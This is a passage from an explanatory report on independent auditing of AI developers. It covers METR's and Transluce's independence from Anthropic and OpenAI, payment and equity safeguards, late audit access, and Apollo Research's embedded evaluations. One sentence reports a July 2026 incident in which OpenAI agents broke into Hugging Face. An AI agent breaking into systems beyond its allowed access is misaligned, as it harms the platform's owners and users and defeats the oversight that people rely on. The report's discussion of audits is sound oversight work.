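Gyges objects that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Similar doubts apply to OpenAI's pilot, since Transluce can send only staff OpenAI approves.

The companies and auditors have addressed some of these concerns. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Transluce is not accepting payment either, and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that keep companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Even with these measures, a company could end a voluntary arrangement, and preventing that would take a law or a binding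 contract.

Auditors also complain that developers bring them in too late. Apollo Research argues that testing the finished model could not have caught failures such as the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Developers have a reason to keep pre-release audits short, since a long audit can delay a launch. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change so much during a 20-day audit that the auditor's version no longer matches the released one.

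Embedding auditors with the developer avoids much of this conflict, because they can work while the developer is still training the model. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. However, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in a company's decisions.
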